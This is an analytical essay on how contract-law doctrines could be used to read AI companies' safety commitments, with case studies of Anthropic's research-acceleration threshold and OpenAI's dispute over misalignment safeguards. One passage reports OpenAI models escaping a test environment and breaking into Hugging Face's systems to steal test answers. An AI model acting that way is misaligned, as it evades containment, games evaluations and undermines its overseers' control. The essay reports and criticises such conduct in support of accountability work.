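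Burton's theory is more informative for someone writing a safety framework, because it leads them to ask what the company gave up when it published the commitment. If the company gave up the chance to release a model before it knew the model was safe, then a rushed finding made to beat a competitor takes that chance back. But the theory works only if the text shows what the company gave up, and vague frameworks often don't. Summers's list deals better with carelessness, because an officer who barely glances at the evidence may not be trying to take anything back.

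### When judges defer to the words

Warner had the right to sell Tom Waits's early recordings, and its contract expressly allowed it to "refrain" from doing so. Third Story Music, which was entitled to a share of the income, found a label that wanted to license some of the songs. A Warner affiliate would agree only if Waits approved, and he refused. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a California appeals court ruled for Warner, holding that a judge may not add a duty of good faith that contradicts an express grant of discretion unless the promise would otherwise be illusory. Warner had guaranteed a minimum payment, so its contract was enforceable without an added duty. Otis Wood had guaranteed Lady Duff-Gordon no minimum, so Cardozo had to imply a duty to work to make their contract enforceable.

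California courts have continued to follow the decision. In 2008, one applied it against the author whose novel inspired *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, who disliked how Disney was licensing his characters. But *Locke v. Warner Bros.* (1997) shows a limit. The director Sondra Locke had a deal that required the studio to consider her film projects but let it reject any it didn't like. She had evidence that it had decided in advance to reject them all. The court let her claim proceed, even though Warner had paid her the guaranteed money, because a jury might find that it had never considered her projects on their merits.

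Courts in Delaware, whose law governs a large share of American companies, also stick closely to a contract's text. The drug company GSK owed a firm called DRIT royalties on a lupus treatment for as long as a certain patent contained a valid claim. In 2015 GSK formally gave up the patent and stopped paying. A jury found bad faith, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the verdict in *Glaxo v. DRIT* (2021) because the contract's definition of a valid claim excluded claims that the owner had given up in this way. The implied duty of good faith exists to fill gaps in a contract, and the court found no gap, so evidence about GSK's motive could not help DRIT.

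A "good faith" requirement in a Delaware contract may constrain decisions less than a reader expects. In *DV Realty v. Policemen's Annuity* (2013), a partnership agreement let investors remove the manager if they decided "in good faith" that the partnership's interests required it. They did so after the manager repeatedly delivered audited accounts late. The agreement did not define good faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the removal. It said that such a decision fails only if it goes so far beyond reasonable judgement that only bad faith could explain it, a test that almost any decision with a written record behind it would pass.

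English courts distinguish a discretion from an absolute right. In *Mid Essex v. Compass* (2013), a hospital trust could deduct money from its caterer's fees for poor service. It made some absurd deductions, including more than £80,000 for a chocolate mousse one day out of date. The trial judge held that the trust had a duty not to act irrationally. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the contract set out how to calculate each deduction, so the trust's only choice was whether to claim money it was owed. If the trust claimed too much, it broke the contract, so the court did not need to examine its motives.

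Later English cases have kept the distinction between discretions and absolute rights. A judgment quoted in HCR Law's *When a lender can't just say no* describes a party exercising a discretion as "making an assessment or choosing from a range of options", taking both sides' interests into account. The duty of rationality applies to that decision but not to an unqualified right to terminate. The International Bar Association's *Macdonald Hotels Ltd & Anor v Bank of Scotland plc* reports that a 2025 case applied the same rule to an unqualified right of refusal. Absolute rights may still be open to some challenges. Mayer Brown's *Braganza (still) doesn't bite* (2026) covers a dispute over the appointment of administrators to run the Glint Pay group of companies. The Court of Appeal rejected a broad duty of rationality but sent to trial the claim that the appointment had an improper purpose.

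A finding that a model is safe is an assessment, but a company's right to release its own product or rewrite its own policy looks more like an absolute right. So a court may examine the rationality of some decisions under a framework and leave others under the same framework alone.

### What "sole discretion" excludes

If a contract leaves a matter to the company's "sole discretion", the company alone decides. The other side cannot insist on a joint decision or ask a court to decide instead. The phrase usually also means that the decision does not have to meet an outside standard of reasonableness, but it does much less to excuse dishonesty or misuse of the power.

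In Canada, parties to a contract cannot exclude the duty in *Wastech* to use discretion in line with the purpose for which it was given. Torys' *Supreme trash talk* (2021) notes that they cannot do so by writing "absolute discretion", or by declaring that the written document is their entire agreement. Three of the nine judges would have let them exclude the duty in clear language. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies the Duty to Exercise Contractual Discretion* suggests that parties can still secure a broad discretion by stating a broad purpose for it in the contract.

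English judges consider more than whether a contract uses the word "discretion". In a case about the airline SpiceJet, described in Mishcon de Reya's *When will a contractual discretion attract a Braganza duty*, the word alone did not create a duty of rationality. In California, "sole discretion" is strongest when it is attached to a specific permission, such as Warner's right to refrain from selling records. Delaware law does not let a partnership agreement abolish the implied duty of good faith, but a detailed agreement can leave nothing for the duty to cover.

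The question a company has to decide may matter more than how much freedom it has in deciding. Cromwell's judgment in *Bhasin* discusses a helicopter lease that let the customer buy the helicopter at its "reasonable fair market value", with the owner setting the figure. The owner could not simply name a price, because the market value did not depend on its wishes and it had to try honestly to find that value. A commitment about "a model that we determine could help a beginner make a biological weapon" also refers to something outside the company's wishes, unlike one about "a model that we consider appropriate to release".

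### One release decision under each test

Suppose an AI company, Northfold, signs a contract with a group of hospitals. It promises not to release a model until its Safety Officer determines that the model cannot give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. Northfold's tests find no such ability. A week later, one of its evaluators sends the officer a memo saying the tests are unreliable because the testers gave the model only one attempt at each question. The officer does not read it. The day before a rival's launch, the officer determines that the model is safe. Northfold releases the model and announces that its tests found no dangerous ability, and the hospitals sue.

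| Test | Likely verdict | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (*Bhasin*, *Callow*) | No breach: the officer believed the finding | Proof that the officer had read the memo and agreed with it |
| Process (*Braganza*) | Breach: the officer ignored a relevant matter | A record showing that the officer had considered the objection and answered it |
| Outcome (*Braganza*) | Probably no breach: a rational officer could have trusted the tests | Proof that the tests were worthless |
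| Purpose (*Wastech*) | Uncertain: it depends on why the officer decided on Monday | An email saying "sign this before they launch", or a contract that lists competitiveness as a purpose |
| Undefined "good faith" (*DV Realty*) | No breach: the test results offer an innocent explanation | Evidence that nobody had looked at the results |
| Express permission (*Third Story*) | Breach remains possible: nothing permits release without a real determination | A clause allowing release "whether or not the review is complete" |

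Under the honesty test, the officer is safer for not having read the memo, so an executive who wants to release on time has a reason to avoid bad news. The process test removes that reason because ignoring the memo is itself a breach. But a breach of process doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The same finding might have been proper if the officer had read the memo and explained why single attempts were good enough.

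The rival's launch is weaker evidence than it looks, because competitors release models often and an honest finding will sometimes come just before a launch. The timing would be stronger evidence if Northfold had cancelled a further week of planned testing, or if the officer normally took a month to make a finding but made this one in an afternoon.

If the contract had instead forbidden the release of any model that scored above 20% on a named test, the case would resemble *Mid Essex*. The hospitals would need only the score, not the memo or the officer's motives, unless the contract also said how to run the test. A fixed number makes the commitment easy to check, but a model that was dangerous in a way the test did not measure would pass.

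### Choosing the words

A company can settle much of this when it writes its framework. Here is a clause for Northfold that does so:

> The Safety Officer decides whether a model may be released. This power exists only to prevent severe harm, and competitors' plans are not a reason to approve a release. The officer must consider the test results, the known weaknesses of the tests, any written objection from staff, and anything else that bears on the risk. The officer may approve a release only after concluding that the risk is below the threshold, and only if a reasonable specialist could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If the evidence does not support a conclusion, the officer may not approve the release.

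The statement of purpose is included because of *Wastech*, and it has to be narrow to be useful. Metro won because its contract referred to efficiency, and an AI company that gives its safety officer the power "to balance safety with continued leadership" has authorised the officer to consider a rival's launch. Some companies sincerely believe that falling behind would make the world less safe. They should say so in the clause, so that readers know the officer may take it into account.

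The list of considerations writes out what the process limb of *Braganza* requires a decision-maker to take into account. Without the list, people would first have to argue about whether a staff objection was relevant. A list can encourage box-ticking. An officer may also treat anything left off it as unimportant, so this one ends with a catch-all phrase. Outsiders would also need to see some written reasons to check whether the officer considered the objections.

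The phrase "as a reasonable specialist with the same evidence could" sets a stricter standard than sincerity. It still allows experts to disagree, because only one reasonable specialist has to be able to reach the conclusion, not all of them. A company that wants to promise less could write "honestly believes", and one that wants to promise more could require its outside reviewers to agree. Writing only "in good faith" is the worst choice. A Canadian judge might take it to mean using the power for its proper purpose, while in Delaware it might mean only that the decision was not inexplicable. A member of the public would probably expect something stricter than either.

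## Thresholds that count as crossed only when the company says so

Northfold's clause controls how an officer decides, but it has no effect if nobody has to decide. A duty that applies "if a model can do our researchers' work" binds the company as soon as the model has the ability, even if nobody has noticed. But if the duty applies only "if we determine" that the model can, the company can reach that finding late without breaking its promise.

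Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an unusually well-documented example. Between April and November 2026, the company rewrote the threshold twice, reported that it had not reached it, let an outside organisation check that report, and then declared that it had reached the threshold.

### The threshold and its arithmetic

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If the models do enough of this work, progress could speed up, and the resulting models would speed it up again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wants to detect when it starts because the other dangers in its policy could then develop very quickly.

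Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that one of two things is true. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic must:

- observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI
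- observe or expect double the fastest rate it has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models
- find it plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling
- think it likely that the trend, if it continued, would bring still greater acceleration.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the gain made in a year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If a normal year multiplies scale by g and progress runs s times as fast, the year's gain is g to the power of s. Someone who took "double" to mean twice the usual gain would look for an 18-fold increase, which corresponds to progress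 running only about 1.3 times as fast.

To apply the test, Anthropic has to compare its progress with what its researchers would have achieved in a year without significant help from AI. It can only estimate this, by judging how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from hiring or computing power, so the test is less exact than the number two makes it look.

### The April and July revisions

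Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and changed how the company applied the threshold. In its changelog, Anthropic called the April revisions "mostly clarificatory" and said it did not regard them as significant changes to substance, but it also wrote that the threshold revision involved "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent. Both descriptions could be true, but a reader who stopped at the first would miss the substantive changes to the threshold.

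The July revision is easier to assess because both texts are public. The April text had only one comparison, with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. In July, Anthropic added the comparison with its fastest past rate. The last condition was met in April if the trend "could lead to" greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to meet.

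Suppose easy discoveries are running out, so a year without AI tools would bring only a threefold gain. The tools raise it to ninefold, the same as in earlier years. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, which satisfies the April comparison. It doesn't satisfy the July comparison, which requires double the earlier rate, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

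Anthropic had a sensible reason for excluding the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. The threshold is supposed to detect a runaway increase, and in that case progress may well stay steady. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It explained which case the new wording left out, but did not say whether its own models were close to it.

### What Anthropic reported in August, and what METR found

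Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the policy changes in its introduction. Zinner quotes the main finding, that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was also "less confident in this assessment" than before.

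The private version of the report, which METR saw for its review, was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private text: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the figures for one leading indicator.

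In the ninefold example, a speed-up of 1.97 gives a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for an exact doubling. These estimates are so uncertain that nobody could reliably tell the two apart. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate but not very informative, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The Canadian judges in *Callow* warned that a half-truth can be dishonest. Anthropic could answer that it had disclosed its falling confidence and privately thought its estimate was on the high side. Those are fair points, but the public sentence still left out the most important possibility.

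METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's review therefore shows that the public text understated how close the call was, but not that Anthropic reached the wrong answer in August.

On the same day in November, METR published a broader study of the pace of Anthropic's AI development by October. AP (2026) summarised the result as around twice the pace of a year earlier. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main analysis used a composite score from many benchmarks and gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a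 confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When they changed an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well.

METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, though it called this figure subjective. It measured the increase against a relatively slow period for Anthropic before late 2025, which could make the increase look larger. Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline, the fastest rate the company had ever sustained without AI's help, so a doubling by METR's measure is not necessarily a doubling under the policy.

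Even well-informed readers had to use their own judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR with some of the people who carried out the study, compared it with Anthropic's policy. She concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Her conclusion was about the autumn, so it is compatible with her colleagues' doubts about July.

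### The determination in the share-offering documents

As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice within about two weeks. Companies can be liable for what they tell investors. Zinner compared the three versions of the filing's warning about AI-driven acceleration.

In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

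The determination rested on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The determination is consistent with that statement because it concerns the company's direction rather than a single model. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed the policy only through those pages would have missed the determination.

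It is also unclear which duties the finding triggered. Anthropic promises an outside review only for "highly capable" models, meaning those it concludes have crossed this threshold. But the November finding was about future models. Read literally, the policy lets Anthropic meet the threshold before it has any highly capable model, and in that case it does not yet have to get a review. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

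On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had also postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also planned to try out a 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one.

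Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, and Amodei presented this one as the company's own initiative, so it may not have resulted from the determination, which came 20 days before the announcement. Like Strong's two years of waiting, the pause counts in Anthropic's favour but doesn't show that crossing the threshold obliges the company to stop. Its length also depends on Anthropic's judgement, since Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

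### Did Anthropic refine the threshold or move it?

The July revision took effect one week before the date on which METR thought a crossing was plausible. The timing is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems, because nobody has much reason to ask whether steady progress counts until a company is close enough to the threshold for the answer to matter. Even honest drafters would tend to rewrite a threshold as their models approached it.

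The direction of the changes is more informative, because both July changes made this threshold harder to meet. Anthropic fixed a problem that could have made the threshold too easy to cross, but left unchanged the April text's suggestion that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

In May it revised another threshold, the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, lowering the bar for harm but probably raising the bar for ability. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A company trying only to avoid its thresholds would have had no reason to lower the bar for harm.

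Anthropic also kept the words "or expect" in July. Without them, it could have waited for the acceleration to show up in its measurements, and it could not have made the November determination, which rested on expectations. This is the best evidence that Anthropic was refining the threshold in good faith. It isn't conclusive, because by November METR had published its doubts and the company had to describe its risks to investors, so it might have been awkward for Anthropic to say anything else.

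Outside criticism may also have prompted some of the rewriting. On 8 May, between the two revisions, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and expected the company to update the report.

On the public evidence, refinement seems the likelier explanation for the July wording. Some internal facts would help to settle the matter:

- **The result under the old wording.** If Anthropic's July data met the April test and failed the July one, the revision changed the outcome. If the data passed both or failed both, it made no difference.
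- **The date of the objection.** Someone who raised the steady-progress problem in April, before the estimates approached two, was probably trying to clarify the test. The same objection looks worse if it first appeared in a meeting about a figure of 1.97.
- **The changes Anthropic rejected.** A record showing that the drafters had seriously considered making the threshold stricter on the company would count in their favour.

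Anthropic could publish the first of these without revealing how it trains its models. Whenever a company revises a threshold, it could apply the old and new wording to the same evidence and report both results. Stating in the changelog that its current models meet neither version would remove most of the suspicion about the revision.

### Why people write vague terms on purpose

Kaplow's point about rules and standards applies to contracts too, as the law professors Robert Scott and George Triantis explained in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). The parties can pay to draft precise terms, or write vague ones and pay lawyers to argue about them later if a dispute arises. Vague terms make sense if disputes are rare, or if a judge looking back will know much more than the drafters could.

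Company takeovers are a good example. Months can pass between signing a merger agreement and completing the deal, and the agreement usually lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" in the meantime. Lawyers negotiate the exceptions at length but seldom say how large a change has to be, though they could easily write a threshold such as "a 40% fall in annual profit".

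Albert Choi and Triantis doubted that this was just a way to save on drafting, since the deals are often worth billions. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), they argued that the cost of litigating a vague clause can itself be useful. It deters a buyer that has merely changed its mind from suing over a small decline, while a buyer whose target has collapsed will still find a lawsuit worthwhile. Because the seller knows this, it has a reason to look after the business.

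*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) shows how the clause works. In April 2017 the German health-care company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. In the next quarter, Akorn's operating income was 84% lower than a year earlier, and the results kept getting worse. Fresenius also learned that Akorn's laboratory data had serious reliability problems. Fresenius withdrew, and Akorn sued to force it to complete the purchase.

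Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Fresenius after a trial. He found that Akorn's decline was severe and largely specific to the company, and that it had already lasted long enough to suggest it would continue for years. He valued the data problems at about $900 million, or 21% of the price, and found them material as well, but he did not make 21% a rule for other deals. No Delaware court had released a buyer on this ground before, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision that December.

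A material-adverse-change clause and Anthropic's threshold are vague for similar reasons, but they differ in who decides whether the condition has been met. Fresenius could say that a material change had occurred, but it had to prove this to a judge who had seen Akorn's internal records. Anthropic's phrase "if we determine" gives the decision to the company that will bear the burden of it. In Scott and Triantis's terms, the company avoids both the expense of precise drafting and the later dispute. Choi and Triantis's argument therefore fails here, because it depends on a buyer who can sue if things get bad enough.

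METR's review was the nearest equivalent to a trial. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish from it. The review also came late, and hindsight is much less useful for a threshold meant to give early warning than for a failed merger, where a judge can still award money.

### Other forms of trigger

The simplest alternative is a fixed number with a fixed method, such as "the threshold is met when our score on this index rises twice as fast as it did in 2024". Anyone with the scores could check it. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so by choosing the method, the company would effectively choose the answer. The method would also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. A fixed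 number works best for something the company can count directly, such as the computing power used in training.

Proxy measures track something that is easier to observe than the danger itself and should change with it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three that companies could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These could give earlier warning than benchmark trends, but a badly chosen proxy can be very inaccurate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company as a whole had sped up by a factor of about two. A trigger based on the polls would have gone off much too soon.

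By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will always be late. The words "or expect" allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast instead. But a forecast is the hardest kind of evidence for an outsider to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. If a company gave a reviewer a dated prediction such as "a factor of 2.5 by next June", the reviewer could at least compare it with the result. A year of such comparisons would show whether the company tends to underestimate the acceleration.

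A presumption changes what happens when nobody is sure. Scott and Triantis noted that parties can choose who has to prove a point as well as what the point is. Under "if we determine", uncertainty leaves the threshold uncrossed. Anthropic's earlier duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold put the burden the other way. Here is a clause that would restore some of that burden:

> We will treat the threshold as met if our central estimate of the speed-up is 1.5 or more, or if an outside reviewer with access to our data finds it plausible that we have met it. We may conclude otherwise only if we publish our reasons within 30 days.

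Under this clause, Anthropic's central estimate of just below two would have started the clock in August. Anthropic could still have concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, and most of the researchers involved would have leaned toward that conclusion. But the company would have had to explain why an estimate so close to two was not enough.

Anthropic already uses something similar elsewhere in its policy. Risk Reports must cover unreleased models that the company judges significantly riskier than earlier ones, and any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as one of these. In that case, the company doesn't have to judge how risky the model is, and a reviewer only has to find out how staff are using it.

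Presumptions produce false alarms, and a cut-off of 1.5 would produce quite a few. They therefore suit duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing an estimate or admitting a reviewer, better than a duty to stop development. If the duty were very burdensome, the pressure that Karnofsky described would shift to the estimate, and the company's researchers would have a strong incentive to put it just below 1.5.

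## Ambiguous wording and who settles what it means

People can still argue about what a clause like this one means. Anthropic could ask whether "our central estimate" covers one indicator or the whole company, and the answer might determine whether the 30 days start. When a sentence has two reasonable readings, the company that wrote it usually chooses between them, sometimes after it knows which one is easier to follow. It can then avoid a duty without revising the text or making any finding about the model.

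### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

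The framework has a table with a row for each rating. One column describes the ability, the next describes the risk, and the last lists the safeguards. In the last column of the row for High cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote:

> Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI's staff use the company's models heavily, and a model that is good at hacking might be able to get around the controls on it.

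The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read the sentence literally. On that reading, the model needed these safeguards because OpenAI had rated it High, and the group saw no sign of them. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the duty applied only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

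The clarification appeared in the system card, the report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". It explained only in a note at the end of a later section on internal deployment that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording could suggest a duty regardless of autonomy. It gave its intended meaning there and promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework. The public therefore learned of the narrower duty after OpenAI had started relying on it.

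The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter duty. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework describes.

### Testing the two readings

The table gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the same row, one column to the left, where OpenAI describes the risk. The risk is that a model with both abilities could bypass the company's monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and if the risk requires both abilities, a safeguard specific to that risk is of little use when a model lacks one of them.

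The Midas Project has the better textual arguments, though. Other duties in that column state their own limits; the safeguards against misuse, for example, apply only to external deployment. The disputed sentence also states a limit, "large-scale internal deployment", so the drafters had thought about when the duty should apply and did not mention autonomy there.

The full sentence also cites an appendix that lists ways to meet the duty. One way is to use tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't act autonomously. The Midas Project interprets the sentence as requiring OpenAI to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in its safeguards report, while OpenAI thinks it doesn't have to write the report if the model lacks autonomy.

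A separate table in the framework covers long-range autonomy. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" when a model has that ability and a High rating in any category. This fits well with the stricter reading, under which a High rating in cybersecurity is enough by itself, while a High rating in biology is enough only if the model also has long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the disputed sentence does little more than make the potential response a firm one.

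Still, the wording was ambiguous. When the framework came out in April 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggested in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, but added that "it's not clear". The footnote supports OpenAI against Calvin, but it also means the problem had been public for ten months before OpenAI said it had "recently realized" it existed.

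Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted it had no robust tests or threshold for this, and it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and its own experts' judgement. Elsewhere in the system card, it reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks. Testers from a US government centre had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

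OpenAI resolved its doubts about hacking by assuming that the model might be dangerous, but it resolved its doubts about autonomy by citing a lack of evidence. The framework treats autonomy as a less mature research topic, which might excuse the missing tests but is a poor reason to assume that the model can't act autonomously.

### Whether OpenAI has reworded the sentence

OpenAI does not appear to have reworded it. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. As of 9 November, its safety posts did not include the rewrite it had promised.

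In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under the California law. The document reuses the definition of High cybersecurity almost word for word, but its table of cyber abilities has no column for safeguards. Its section on mitigations promises "appropriate safety mitigations" in general terms, which gives critics much less to hold the company to.

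The condition OpenAI had relied on in February soon became harder to dismiss. In July two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a hacking test. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The breach doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, since these were later models. It also happened during a test, which may not count as large-scale internal deployment.

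OpenAI has since greatly expanded its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for monitoring at roughly a fifth of that used to run the monitored models. This gives some idea of how much can depend on how a company interprets ambiguous wording.

The breach also showed that another phrase in the framework is unclear. A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston pointed out that this might require deeper access to a computer's operating system than the models had shown. However, a model can also reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This second test does not mention severity, so the breach could have met the threshold whatever "of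 all severity levels" means.

### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

Under section 206 of the Restatement of Contracts, a court choosing between reasonable meanings of a contract term generally prefers the one that "operates against the party who supplies the words". The official comment explains that the drafter is more likely to know about an uncertainty, and may even leave a term obscure on purpose and decide later which meaning to assert. Nothing public shows that OpenAI left the wording obscure on purpose, but the rule doesn't require proof of motive, and it favours the Midas Project's reading of the disputed sentence.

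Judges usually read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it only as a last resort, after studying the rest of the document and any evidence of what the parties meant. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), an employee sued after a hacker obtained workers' tax information. His employment contract sent disputes to a private arbitrator but did not clearly say whether workers could bring claims as a group. An appeals court read the contract against the employer, which had drafted it. The US Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, because arbitration depends on consent and reading the contract against its drafter could not establish that the company had consented to group claims.

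Courts are also less willing to apply the rule when both sides negotiated the wording. Nobody negotiated the Preparedness Framework with OpenAI, so that limit would not help the company. But because there is no other party, a court may never get to apply the rule.

A safety framework needs a rule that resolves ambiguous wording in favour of protection from severe harm. This will usually, but not always, mean choosing the reading the company likes less. Suppose a company promises to publish "our test results", and the results include working instructions for an attack. Reading that promise against the company would require it to put those instructions online.

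### When the party that pays also interprets the promise

American employee benefits law covers a situation closer to an AI company's. An employer writes a benefit plan, and the employer or its insurer often both decides what the plan means and pays the claims.

In 1980 the tyre maker Firestone sold its plastics division, and most of the salaried staff kept their jobs with the new owner. Several claimed severance pay, which Firestone's plan provided for workers released because of a "reduction in work force". Firestone, which ran the plan and paid benefits from its own money, decided that the sale was not a reduction. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges should interpret a plan for themselves unless it gives the administrator discretion to decide who is eligible or what the terms mean. Firestone's plan did not give it that discretion, so judges owed its interpretation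 no deference.

Employers responded by writing that discretion into their plans. If a plan has such a clause, a court normally asks only whether the administrator's interpretation was reasonable, and several federal appeals courts have held that the rule of reading ambiguous wording against the drafter no longer applies. Adding one sentence to a plan can therefore reverse the result in an ambiguous case. More than twenty states have restricted these clauses in insurance policies.

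The courts take the conflict of interest into account. Wanda Glenn, who worked for the retailer Sears, had a heart condition and claimed disability benefits from MetLife, which both decided claims and paid them. MetLife encouraged her to tell the government that she could not work, and received most of the back payment when the government agreed. MetLife then decided that she could do a desk job and stopped her benefits. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held that judges must weigh such a conflict along with the other evidence. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less if the insurer keeps its claims staff apart from its finance staff or penalises mistakes whichever side they favour.

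A 1974 federal law and its regulations also require administrators to explain denials in writing. The denial must give the specific reasons, identify the plan terms the administrator relied on, and describe any further information the claimant needs to supply. Many courts will not let an administrator later defend the denial with a reason it left out.

OpenAI's note would fall short of that standard. OpenAI quoted the words "in conjunction with" but did not say that they came from the risk column, or explain why they limited a duty in another column. It named a substitute test for autonomy but did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. Meeting the standard might have added only a paragraph to the system card, and critics could then have checked both the reading and the evidence.

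### Company officers as interpreters

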